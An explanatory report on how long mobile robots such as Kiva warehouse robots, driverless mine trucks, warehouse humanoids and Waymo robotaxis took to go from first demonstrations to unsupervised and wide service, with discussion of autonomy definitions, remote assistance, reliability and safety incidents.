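# How long mobile robots take to become autonomous in structured and unstructured environments

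## Autonomy, structured environments and how to count the years

A mobile robot is a machine that moves under its own power to do a job, such as carrying shelves, hauling ore, driving passengers or vacuuming a floor. Engineers supervise nearly every kind at first. Some kinds were working without supervision within a few years of their first trials, while driverless cars took more than a decade.

That order is odd, because roads are more structured than homes or deserts, with lanes, signs, speed limits and police. *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) already cited robot vacuum cleaners in homes and robotic vehicles that had raced across the desert. California first permitted driverless testing and deployment on its roads on 2 April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April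 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The apparent size of the gap depends a good deal on how one defines "autonomous" and "structured", and on when one starts counting.

### Autonomy and remote help

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the ability to do intended tasks based on the robot's current state and its own sensing, "without human intervention". It classifies an arm that a person steers remotely as a "robotic device", not a robot.

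That definition does not account for a person who is ready to intervene but has not yet done so. Few people would call a car autonomous if a safety driver sat behind the wheel for a thousand miles, even if the driver touched nothing. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", though that section had not come into force as of June 2026. BSI (2023), the British standards body, similarly changed its definition of remote driving to include watching the road from afar while ready to step in.

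Autonomy here therefore means doing a task without a person controlling the robot or standing by to take over. Sources differ on whether it is a matter of degree. *Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020), an article about aviation, argues that it is yes or no, because a system either does the task alone or has supervision. The framework for unmanned systems from NIST, the US standards institute, uses three scales, which cover the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and independence from people. Its example is a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but which nobody considers highly autonomous. The two views can be reconciled, because a yes-or-no answer is enough for one task in one place, while comparing robots also requires naming the task and the place.

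Remote help can be teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere moves the robot directly, or remote assistance, in which the person answers the robot's questions or suggests a route while the robot keeps control. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless cars, makes the same distinction between a "remote driver", who brakes, steers, accelerates or shifts gear in real time, and a "remote assistant", who gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot handle.

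Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any moment for 3,000 robotaxis, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, too few to watch every car at once. Seventy agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, they could give an average of less than two minutes of help per ride.

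The real amount of help could be far below that ceiling, but outsiders cannot check. All seven US companies investigated in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) refused to disclose how often their staff assist the vehicles. The companies also differ in what they let staff do. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, wrote in a reply published by Markey's office that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla's staff can remotely drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo is a borderline case. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (Reuters, 2026) describes a procedure in which US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, though the company told Congress that this had never happened outside training.

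Under the definition above, a car that asks for advice still counts as autonomous if it stays safe when no answer comes. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, treats frequent calls for help as a cost problem and worries more about a confused car that fails to call. But advice can also cause harm. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, although Waymo, like the other companies, had maintained that its system can reject bad suggestions. Help on request should therefore be recorded in a separate column from autonomy.

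### What makes a place structured

Engineers use "structured" to mean different things. *Real-time trajectory planning for automated vehicle safety and performance in dynamic environments* (2020) calls a place structured if it has a lane to follow, and treats whether the obstacles move as a separate property. *Occupancy Map Building through Bayesian Exploration* (2017) uses the word for networks of corridors, so an underground mine is structured even without lanes. Kemp and colleagues describe a stricter kind of structure in factories, where the robot handles a few known objects, mechanical feeders hold parts in position, engineers set the lighting, and people usually have to stay out while the robot moves.

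"Structured" covers several properties, and a place can have some without the others. The four that matter most for mobile robots are a fixed layout, known objects, control over who enters, and enforceable rules. Six kinds of place compare roughly as follows.

| Place | Fixed layout | Known objects | Control over who enters | Enforceable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Yes; the owner can build it around the robot | Mostly; the owner has a list of the stock | Yes | Yes, for staff |
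| Mine | Digging changes it, but the operator plans the changes | Mostly trucks, diggers and rock | Yes | Yes, for staff |
| City street | Mostly, apart from roadworks and closures | No | No | Partly; people break them |
| Pavement | Mostly, apart from clutter | No | No | Few |
| Open terrain | No; nobody arranged it, and weather alters it | No | Rarely, though often nobody comes | Almost none |
| Home | Walls stay put, belongings move | No; every home differs | Partly; the household lives there | None a robot can rely on |

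The street is structured in its rules but much less so in who and what turns up. Its layout is also less fixed than it looks on a map. California's regulations have separate definitions for detours, for temporary routes that would otherwise be illegal for some large vehicles, and for "avoidance areas" that emergency officials can order a driverless fleet to leave. Rules make other drivers more predictable, but the robot has to obey them too, and under the British act a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel legally as well as safely. A mine operator can send home anyone who breaks the rules, but a robotaxi has to cope with a cyclist who runs a red light.

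Unstructured environments still have some order. *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* explains that they are hard because the robot never has complete knowledge of its surroundings and cannot assume that its actions have worked. But it also points out that robots can exploit regularities, such as the division of buildings into hallways, rooms and doors, or the handles on most cups. Open terrain is probably the worst case for sensing. *Field robots*, an overview from the professional engineering body IEEE, lists shifting ground, vegetation that blocks sensors, dust and rain on the optics, and satellite navigation and radio links that drop out.

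Robots have nonetheless worked in such terrain, which suggests that the table leaves out how serious an error is. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, conclude that autonomy works where the environment is "controlled or forgiving". An error of 10 centimetres is harmless when a robot crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The seriousness of an error depends on the task as well as the place, and adding structure such as painted lanes does not change it.

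### The operating domain

Developers can choose the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which they design a system, which engineers call its "operational design domain". *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, part of the University of York's safety guidance, requires the developer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the chosen conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by coming to a stable stop. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to restrict the conditions further.

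That last step is why a robot becomes autonomous sooner in a narrower domain. Each condition the developer excludes removes a set of situations that would otherwise need both a working response and evidence that the response works. For example, a taxi that never drives in snow needs no safety record in snow. Regulators can also impose such limits. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that California's 2026 rules allow the state to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions.

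NIST's washing machine is an extreme case of this idea, since its operating domain is the inside of a drum. A narrower domain means that fewer people can use the service. It also makes dates misleading when they are given without the domain. For example, "driverless by 2020" was true in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, but almost nowhere else.

### Three dates for every robot

Three dates for each kind of robot are more informative than a single "year of autonomy". The first demonstration is the first time a robot does the task in public, usually with staff present. The first unsupervised service is the first regular service to customers with nobody on board or at the controls. Wide service is unsupervised service in many places, at a scale that ordinary customers can rely on. The date of wide service is a judgement call, and people will disagree about it by a few years.

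California's permits follow a similar order. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. For light vehicles, each phase requires 50,000 miles. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours, and ten cars with the same daily mileage as Waymo's would need about four weeks. A mileage requirement of this size therefore doesn't explain why driverless cars took so long.

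The choice of starting date can make progress in robotics look slow or fast. Waymo opened its driverless rides in Phoenix to the public in 2020. That was over thirty years after a German test van steered itself along an empty stretch of motorway in the 1980s, fifteen years after robotic vehicles first finished a desert race in 2005, and eleven years after Google started its car project in 2009.

It is probably fairest to count the years from the first demonstration of the task that the service later performs. A van following an empty lane has a much easier task than a taxi in traffic, so its demonstration is a starting point for lane-keeping but not for robotaxis. By the same reasoning, a teleoperated demonstration should not count as a starting point at all. Kemp and colleagues describe a Japanese humanoid, HRP-2, that fetched a drink from a refrigerator while a person supplied much of the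 control. This showed something about the robot's arms and hands, but rather little about its autonomy. Rivière and Denain note that a more recent demonstration, of 1X's household robot Neo watering plants, does not appear to have been autonomous.

Some kinds of robot have been demonstrated but have not yet entered unsupervised service, so only a minimum wait is known for them, and it grows every year. Leaving them out makes the average wait look shorter than it is, because it excludes the slowest cases.

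### Reliability over many steps

Much of the time between a demonstration and a service goes into making failures rare. Engineers measure reliability in nines (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on), and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is often trivial for a single action, but it matters for a long chore, which consists of many actions.

Take a chore of 50 steps, and suppose that one failed step ruins it, that failures are independent, and that the robot cannot repeat a step. The chance of finishing is the success rate per step multiplied by itself 50 times:

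- at 99% per step, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so the chore succeeds about 61% of the time;
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95, so it succeeds about 95% of the time.

For a daily chore, that is the difference between failing about two days in five and failing about once in three weeks. A one-afternoon demonstration could easily look the same in both cases.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Rivière and Denain give a 95% success rate for a Physical Intelligence robot that folds T-shirts and shorts. At that rate, a basket of twenty items would be folded without a failure only about 36% of the time, but one badly folded shirt matters little.

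Recovering from failed steps changes the result even more. If each step again has a 99% chance of success, and the robot detects every failure and retries the step once with the same odds, only one step in 10,000 fails for good and the chore succeeds 99.5% of the time. If the robot detects and retries only nine failures in ten, the chore succeeds about 95% of the time, the same as if every step were 99.9% reliable without retries. If it detects and retries only half of them, the chore succeeds about 78% of the time. A robot that detects and retries failed steps may therefore complete the chore more often than a more precise robot that does not.

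Retrying helps less when the cause of the failure is still there. A robot that cannot grip an odd drawer handle will probably fail on the second attempt too. Such failures also cluster in particular homes. If the robot completes every step in half of all homes and 98% of steps in the other half, the average is still 99%, and the chore now succeeds about 68% of the time overall. But it fails nearly two times in three in the difficult homes, and the owners of those homes are the ones who will return the robot.

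Some errors leave a robot no chance to try again. Rivière and Denain single out cooking as a task where timing makes mistakes unrecoverable. A self-driving car cannot undo a collision either, though it can often stop to gain time when its confidence is low.

A robot can also recover by asking a person for help. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that picks and stows goods, calls staff on the rare occasions when it cannot handle an item. Enough such calls could raise the success rate on the 50-step chore from 61% to nearly 100% without any improvement in the robot, so a maker's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of calls.

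## Warehouse robots and mine trucks on sites arranged for them

Two kinds of robot have worked for about twenty years on sites whose owners control the layout and who enters. One is the shelf-carrying robot made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon later bought, and the other is the driverless truck that hauls ore and waste rock in open-pit mines. Both went from first trials to regular commercial work in about three years or less.

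### Kiva's warehouse floor

Mick Mountz founded Kiva in January 2003. He had worked at Webvan, an online grocer that failed in 2001, partly because it never found a cheap way to assemble orders. Warehouse workers spent hours a day walking between shelves, so Kiva brought the shelves to them. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes a squat robot that drives under a shelving unit about a metre wide, lifts it and carries it to a station. A worker at the station takes out the item that a laser pointer marks.

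In an ordinary warehouse, such a robot would have to work out where it was, find the right shelf, and avoid people, forklifts and other robots. Kiva's sites made each of these easy:

- The robot finds its position by reading a grid of coded stickers on the floor, which Robohub lists among the system's five key components.
- It doesn't have to recognise a shelf, because a database records where every shelf stands and what is on it.
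- It keeps reporting its position to a central system, which makes one robot wait if two would meet. The robots have infrared sensors too, but Xconomy's *Kiva’s Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide* attributes the lack of collisions to the constant reporting.
- People stay out. Fences typically surround the areas where robots follow stickers, according to Amazon.

This left the robot with very little to do. It planned its route across the grid with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. Wurman and colleagues call many of the system's techniques "textbook implementations of well-known algorithms", and the Xconomy article described the individual robots as having "very little intelligence and no initiative". A central program handled the harder computing problem of deciding, for the whole site, which robot should bring which shelf to which worker.

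Staff could adapt a Kiva site for the robots even while it was running. An electrician once had to drive a cherry picker onto the floor of a working site to reach the rafters. Staff marked off a large area in the software, and the robots drove around it and kept delivering shelves. The robots didn't have to detect the cherry picker, identify it or predict where it would go next.

Kiva ran two three-month pilots in spring 2005, one in a candy warehouse and one for the office supplier Staples. Its first permanent site, a Staples warehouse in Pennsylvania, opened in summer 2006 with 30 robots and soon had more than 150. Kiva therefore took a little over two years from its founding to reach a pilot and about three and a half to reach regular service. It had earlier technology to build on. Wurman and colleagues point out that guided vehicles had carried heavy loads such as paper rolls around warehouses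 since the 1950s. Kiva added the use of hundreds of cheap robots working together.

Kiva's robots arguably reached wide service in 2012, when the company had systems in more than 30 warehouses, according to the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Amazon bought Kiva that year for $775 million (Wessling, 2022, *A decade after acquiring Kiva, Amazon unveils its first AMR*). Amazon has since deployed its millionth robot and now uses robots at more than 300 sites. The million robots include several later designs, and Rivière and Denain note that most have limited autonomy.

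Amazon has kept improving the central system as well as the robots, and eventually added machine learning to Kiva's design in the traffic control. Shao (2026), in *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*, reports that the central system has to keep three to four thousand robots moving at once without collisions. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said the company fed its driving records into an AI system and after six months had a coordination algorithm that was 10% better.

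### Sharing the floor with people

In June 2022 Amazon announced Proteus, a robot that carries wheeled carts of packages. *The Amazon robots are here* (Mui, 2022) reports that it does not have to stay in a caged-off area. The first one dates from October 2022 and was deployed in Nashville. Amazon calls Proteus its first autonomous mobile robot. By the definition used here, Amazon's older robots were already autonomous, since nobody drives them, but only inside caged-off areas.

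Proteus works without a fence, so it has to do most of what the site did for fenced robots. It has no stickers to follow, so it builds a map and uses its sensors to locate itself on it, a method called simultaneous localization and mapping. It chooses its own path. It also has to detect carts, other robots and people, and stop when something comes too close. Stopping is nearly always safe for a robot that moves at about 4 km/h, the speed Rivière and Denain give for Proteus, but it can be dangerous for a car on a busy road.

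The site still makes Proteus's work a good deal easier. The robot lifts one kind of cart, a central system assigns its jobs, and Amazon employs "floor monitors" who clear away stray objects and spills. Technicians take each robot apart every 13 weeks to clean its cameras and sensors.

Proteus came ten years after Amazon bought Kiva and sixteen after the first permanent Kiva site, but the technology didn't need that long. In 2008, Wurman and colleagues already mentioned a commercial robot, Aethon's Tug, that moved supply carts around hospitals, where the corridors are full of people. Amazon probably waited partly because its fenced robots worked and it could keep buying more of them.

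### Driverless trucks in mines

A mine is harder to arrange for autonomous vehicles than a warehouse. Roads move as the pit grows, rain changes the surface, and haul roads can't be marked with stickers. Mistakes are also much more dangerous, because the vehicles are so heavy. The most common truck in Komatsu's autonomous fleet carries about 290 tonnes.

The mine operator supplies a digital map in place of the floor grid. According to Construction Sales, each autonomous truck follows a predefined course by satellite positioning, while a central controller tracks its location, speed and direction. Each truck connects to the controller over a wireless network and stops if it loses the connection. Someone must survey the roads and update the map whenever the pit changes.

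Mines generally have rules that keep people and manned machines away from the driverless trucks, and vehicles that must enter the area can carry a screen showing where each truck is about to go. Operators watch the trucks from control rooms. Robotics & Automation News (2018) reports that Rio Tinto, a mining company, runs its trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 km away. These operators can tell a truck to take a particular turn, but the truck drives itself, so their work is closer to dispatching than to teleoperation.

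Work on autonomous trucks for surface mines began in the mid-1990s, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US mine-safety research institute NIOSH. In 2005, Komatsu started a trial at a Codelco copper mine in Chile, and it began commercial service there in January 2008 (Mining Weekly, 2018), three years after the trial started and more than ten years after development began. An underground diamond mine in South Africa was already using automated trucks by 2006, before Komatsu's commercial service began, with an access control system that kept people out of the production area.

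Komatsu and its second customer, Rio Tinto, give different dates for the same deployment. Komatsu dates its successful deployment to late 2008, while Rio Tinto (2014) describes a truck project that started in 2007, a trial in one pit in 2009 and 2010, and deployment in 2012. Caterpillar, Komatsu's main rival, also dates its first commercial-scale operation to 2012, at mines owned by Fortescue (Caterpillar, 2026).

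The trucks then spread slowly. Komatsu had just over 100 in operation ten years after the first commercial service. Komatsu (2026) announced its thousandth in April 2026, so the next 900 took eight years. Caterpillar went from 100 trucks in 2017 to 690 at the end of 2024 and aims for more than 2,000 by 2030, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). Caterpillar had 827 in 2025, according to the Canadian Mining Journal. The Chinese company EACON has overtaken both with more than 2,000 trucks in China, but nearly all are wide-body trucks, which are smaller than those Komatsu and Caterpillar automate.

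Haight and Burgess-Limerick count 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The trucks therefore came into wide service around 2020, give or take a few years. Spreading them took roughly four times as long as getting from the first trial to the first commercial mine.

### Collisions and stoppages

Many of the recorded accidents result from how the site was arranged. In one collision, a control room operator told a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the truck detected an oncoming water cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The cart's driver, who was not fully aware of the truck's route despite having a screen that displayed it, suffered minor injuries.

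*BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that two BHP trucks lost traction on a rain-soaked road at the Jimblebar mine in March 2019 and hit each other at night, with nobody working nearby. Driverless trucks had also collided at a Fortescue site the month before. Fully Loaded quotes the regulator's reminder that somebody must verify local conditions, which staff in a Perth control room cannot see directly.

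Driverless mine trucks are designed to stop for safety when they lose their connection, but they can be dangerous when they start moving again. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss in which a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped as designed. Two workers went to recover them by hand, and both trucks drove forward while the workers were trying to board. Australia's Mining Monthly reports a similar case in which a truck reversed into an excavator after communications returned from an outage. The excavator's operator could not swing the boom out of the way in time, but was unhurt.

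Whether driverless trucks are safer overall depends on what one counts. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, compared manned and driverless trucks at one Western Australian mine over five years. Manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11% fewer. With driverless trucks, the most common hazard changed from driver awareness to road conditions. By contrast, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites records from Jimblebar showing that the truck incident rate fell by more than 90% over four years spanning the switch to automation.

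The first comparison is probably the better guide to the effect of removing the driver, since a before-and-after figure also includes the effect of everything else that changed at the mine. A rate of 866 incidents per million hours means one for every seven weeks of continuous driving, so most incidents must have been minor, and a small fall in the total could hide a large fall in injuries. Caterpillar claimed in *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) that its system had hauled 8.6 billion tonnes with no reported injuries.

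### What it costs to arrange a site

Kiva's prices give a rough idea of what warehouse robots cost. A system like the one at Staples in Pennsylvania would have cost $5 million, according to Xconomy's *Kiva’s Robots Bring New Meaning to Movable Shelves*. With about 150 robots, that is about $33,000 per robot, including the shelves, stations and software.

Wurman and colleagues wrote that customers usually expected a system to pay for itself in one to three years. In their own example, a large bookseller with 200 robots would employ 50 fewer people at a time and save $2 million a year. At the Staples price per robot, that system would cost about $6.7 million and take a little over three years to pay for itself, slightly longer than the expected range. Wages have risen since then, which helps the case for robots.

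Customers accepted this partly because conventional warehouse automation, with its conveyors and sorting machines, typically cost tens of millions of dollars and took one to two years to install. Kiva said it could equip a 50-station warehouse in weeks. Stickers and fences were small changes by comparison, although the Daily Herald's *How Amazon triggered a robot arms race* reports that retailers later began asking for almost perfectly flat floors to suit their robots. Robots also add to running costs. Amazon says that the advanced robots at its newest type of warehouse, in Louisiana, require 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles.

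Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, began work on converting its trucks to driverless operation in 2020 with the equipment maker Epiroc and the automation firm ASI Mining. Process Online's *Autonomous mine meets safety metrics* (2023) reports that the first ten trucks were driverless by March 2023. The conversion was complete by November 2025, with 78 trucks from two manufacturers. It took five years, longer than Komatsu needed to get from its first trial to its first commercial mine, though Roy Hill's suppliers were also developing a system that could run different makes of truck.

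Much of the effort goes into preparing the site, however many trucks use it. The site needs a network, surveyed roads, retrained staff and pit patrollers, who look after the autonomous area on the ground. A mine with 80 giant trucks can afford this, but a small quarry can't. Denise Johnson, who runs Caterpillar's mining division, told investors that the company was developing a "lighter touch, and lower cost" version for quarries. Several makers say their newer systems need less bandwidth and fewer pit patrollers, and some systems, already in use in China, let manned and driverless vehicles mix more freely. Like Proteus, these trucks have to handle more themselves because they rely less on the site's preparation.

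### Picking by arm

In both industries robots took over the carrying, but people still picked each item off a Kiva shelf, and people still dig the ore and load it into the trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that researchers have worked on automatic excavators since at least 1999, but that mining companies judged that the cost and risk outweighed the benefits. However, manufacturers now offer automatic bucket filling for underground loaders.

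Arranging the site helps less with picking because the difficulty is in the objects. A warehouse can list everything it stocks, but a robot still has to handle items as different as a bag of sweets and a book. Amazon's picking arm, Vulcan, uses touch sensing to help work out how to grasp an item in a crowded bin. It works at close to human speed but, according to Rivière and Denain, it is fixed in place, can reach only a limited area and works in a zone without people. It was still officially in a beta phase in early 2025, almost twenty years after the first permanent Kiva site.

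Boston Dynamics' Stretch does an easier version of the job, unloading heavy cardboard boxes from containers. It appears to be faster than a person, and Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000. But it is autonomous only while unloading, and an employee must first bring it to the right place.

The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse robots at over 99%, possibly 99.9%. Kiva's system could present a worker with a new shelf every six seconds, or 600 an hour. An arm that kept up that pace would fail as follows:

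| Success rate per pick | Time between failures at 600 picks an hour |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.999% | about a week |

Brady told the same panel that Amazon aims for the last of these. The company ships about 13.5 billion packages a year, so a 99% success rate would leave 135 million exceptions for people to sort out, while a 99.999% rate would leave 135,000.

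Figures on how often robots call for help are rare, but Nomagic, a Polish-American maker of picking robots, has supplied some. *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company added a learned model to its robots at a Swiss online retailer. The model turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and Nomagic targeted the situations in which the robots most often got stuck. Calls for human help caused by the robots fell by about half. This is a useful improvement, but only about 30% of the way to another nine of reliability on a logarithmic scale.

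The learned model does not reach 99.9% by itself, but Nomagic says it does when combined with older, conventional software that catches errors and enforces safety. Markus Wulfmeier, the company's chief scientist, told Kahn that training in simulation and on human demonstrations can reach about 80% on a fairly wide range of tasks, which is nearly useless in a warehouse. In his view, a robot often stops being economical if it needs a person even once an hour. This standard may be too strict, since one person could in principle look after 30 robots if each call took two minutes. But a stuck arm also delays whatever comes after it. An arm with the speed in the table would fail Wulfmeier's standard at 99% and only just pass it at 99.9%.

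### Humanoids in warehouses in late 2026

Humanoid robots might avoid much of the rearranging, since a robot with legs and two arms could in theory use a building designed for people. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the company's long-term goal was for its robots to go where people go. Shao reports that Agility is starting with jobs that involve predictable settings and repetitive movements, such as lifting bins onto high shelves in narrow aisles.

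Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 bins for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market-research blog. That is a small amount compared with the work of Nomagic's fixed arms, which make two million picks a month for one customer, the fashion retailer Zalando.

Other humanoids are further behind. Figure released an hour of uncut video of one sorting parcels, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but it was about four times slower than a worker. Rivière and Denain knew of no real-world deployment for that task as of February 2026. In November 2026, GXO and the robot maker Apptronik agreed to test Apptronik's Apollo humanoid in working warehouses from 2027, on jobs that include picking, packing and moving bins. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid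 robots* (2026) reports that the rollout would span four years, starting in North America in late 2027, and depends on the robots meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety.

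## Robotaxis from the first road tests to driverless service

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Unlike a mine operator, a robotaxi company can't rebuild the roads, keep strangers off them or retrain the other drivers. The first company to succeed took about ten years to get from convincing drives on public roads to a driverless service that anyone could use, and about six more to reach fifteen American cities.

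### The long drives and the DARPA races

By 1995, cars could steer themselves long distances on motorways. That summer, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan that used a camera and software to stay in its lane. The software steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (98.2%), while the researchers worked the accelerator and brake. The same year, a Mercedes equipped by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove more than 1,600 km on a trip to Denmark. It controlled its own speed, overtook slower cars and reached 175 km/h.

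The Mercedes drove itself for about 95% of the distance, but a person had to step in about every 9 km on average. Interventions would have to become 10,000 times less frequent to reach one every 90,000 km, which is several years of driving for most people.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then ran three races for cars with nobody inside. In 2004 the best entry covered a little over 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a closed air base in California, where the cars had to obey traffic laws while sharing the road with each other and a few dozen human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles.

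Driverless vehicles failed in the desert but succeeded in something like city traffic three years later, which encouraged some very optimistic forecasts. But DARPA had prepared the air base for the race. It had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights, and the human drivers were professionals who had been told to drive properly.

Google hired several of the leading engineers from these races and started its own project in 2009. One early goal was to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes on public roads in California without the person at the wheel intervening, and the team finished the tenth in 2010. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, began testing without drivers in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017, and opened its driverless rides there to the public in October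 2020.

The length of the wait depends on which of these events one counts as the start:

| Starting point | Years to first unsupervised service (2020) | Years to wide service (about 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Long motorway drives, 1995 | 25 | 31 |
| First finished desert race, 2005 | 15 | 21 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | 19 |
| Start of Google's project, 2009 | 11 | 17 |
| Google's ten routes, 2010 | 10 | 16 |
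| Mahan's ride in Austin, 2015 | 5 | 11 |

The ten routes are probably the fairest to count as the first demonstration, because they were the first to include most of what a taxi has to deal with, such as pedestrians, traffic lights and ordinary drivers. Counting from then, unsupervised service took ten years, compared with three for Komatsu's mine trucks.

### Waymo's size in late 2026

For several years, Waymo's driverless service barely spread beyond Phoenix. It opened to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles only in 2024, and it operated in six metropolitan areas by February 2026. Expansion then sped up. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September, and *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives a total of fifteen cities at the end of October.

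The number of rides has grown less steadily. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, collected Waymo's public figures, which rose from 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026. In mid-November 2026 a spokesperson still gave the number as "over half a million". Waymo (2025) had expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. But FutureSearch estimates that weekly driverless mileage grew from 3.9 million in the second quarter to about 6 million in late November. It puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles, the number covered by recalls that month.

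Most of this service is in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September. If the national total was between 500,000 and 600,000, California had 60 to 70% of it. The table gives 2026 as a compromise, because a resident of San Francisco could reasonably date wide service to 2024, while someone in Boston would say that it hasn't arrived.

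Waymo intends to grow much faster. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, and *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) gives an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To meet the 2026 target, Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year, nearly as many as it has put on the road so far.

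### How a robotaxi works

Companies differ in the details, and newer systems merge several of the following steps into one large neural network, but a typical robotaxi does roughly this many times a second:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras capture colour, signs and signals. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the distance to surfaces all around the car. Radar measures how fast things are approaching and copes better with rain and fog.
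2. **Finding its position.** The car matches what it senses against a detailed map that staff made in advance, and so works out where it is to within about 10 centimetres. The map also stores lanes, kerbs, stop lines and the position of each traffic light, so the software knows where to look for them.
3. **Recognising and tracking.** Software groups the sensor readings into objects, labels them as cars, cyclists, traffic cones and so on, and follows each one over time.
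4. **Predicting.** For every moving object the software estimates several possible paths and how likely each is. A pedestrian at the kerb might wait, cross or turn round.
5. **Planning.** The software compares many possible paths for the car itself, scores them for safety, legality, progress and comfort, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes.
6. **Stopping or asking.** If no path scores well enough, the car slows or stops, and may send a question to a remote assistant.

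Steps 4 and 5 are hard to separate, because other people react to what the car does. A driver in the next lane may let the car in if it starts to move over, and close the gap if it hesitates. The planner therefore needs predictions of how others would respond to each candidate path.

Much of this existed in 2009. Most of the teams that finished the Urban Challenge used a spinning lidar on the roof, and they had maps, accurate positioning and workable planners. Recognition and prediction were still immature. Lidar could show that something the size of a person was standing near the road, but software was poor at working out whether it was a person, which way they were facing, or whether they were holding a stop sign. The teams hadn't needed to solve this because the air base had no pedestrians.

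Recognition improved quickly after 2012, when neural networks with many layers began to beat older methods at labelling images. Waymo's engineers told The Verge in 2018 that work with Google's AI researchers had cut errors in detecting pedestrians a hundredfold within months. Careful engineering in 2009 would probably not have achieved this without the change in method. Much of the ten-year wait was therefore for advances in machine learning, which a company could hardly have sped up by spending more on cars and test drivers.

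Predicting what road users would do took longer than recognising them. People can correctly label a cyclist in a photograph, but a cyclist approaching a junction may not yet have decided where to go. The software has to learn from recordings of what people did, which contain few examples of unusual behaviour.

### Why traffic law did not make the task easy

Traffic law makes other people easier to predict only to the extent that they obey it. In 2009, one of Google's self-driving cars couldn't get through a four-way stop. The law gives priority to whoever stops first, so the car waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept creeping forward. Google's engineers later had their cars edge forward too, to signal that they were about to go.

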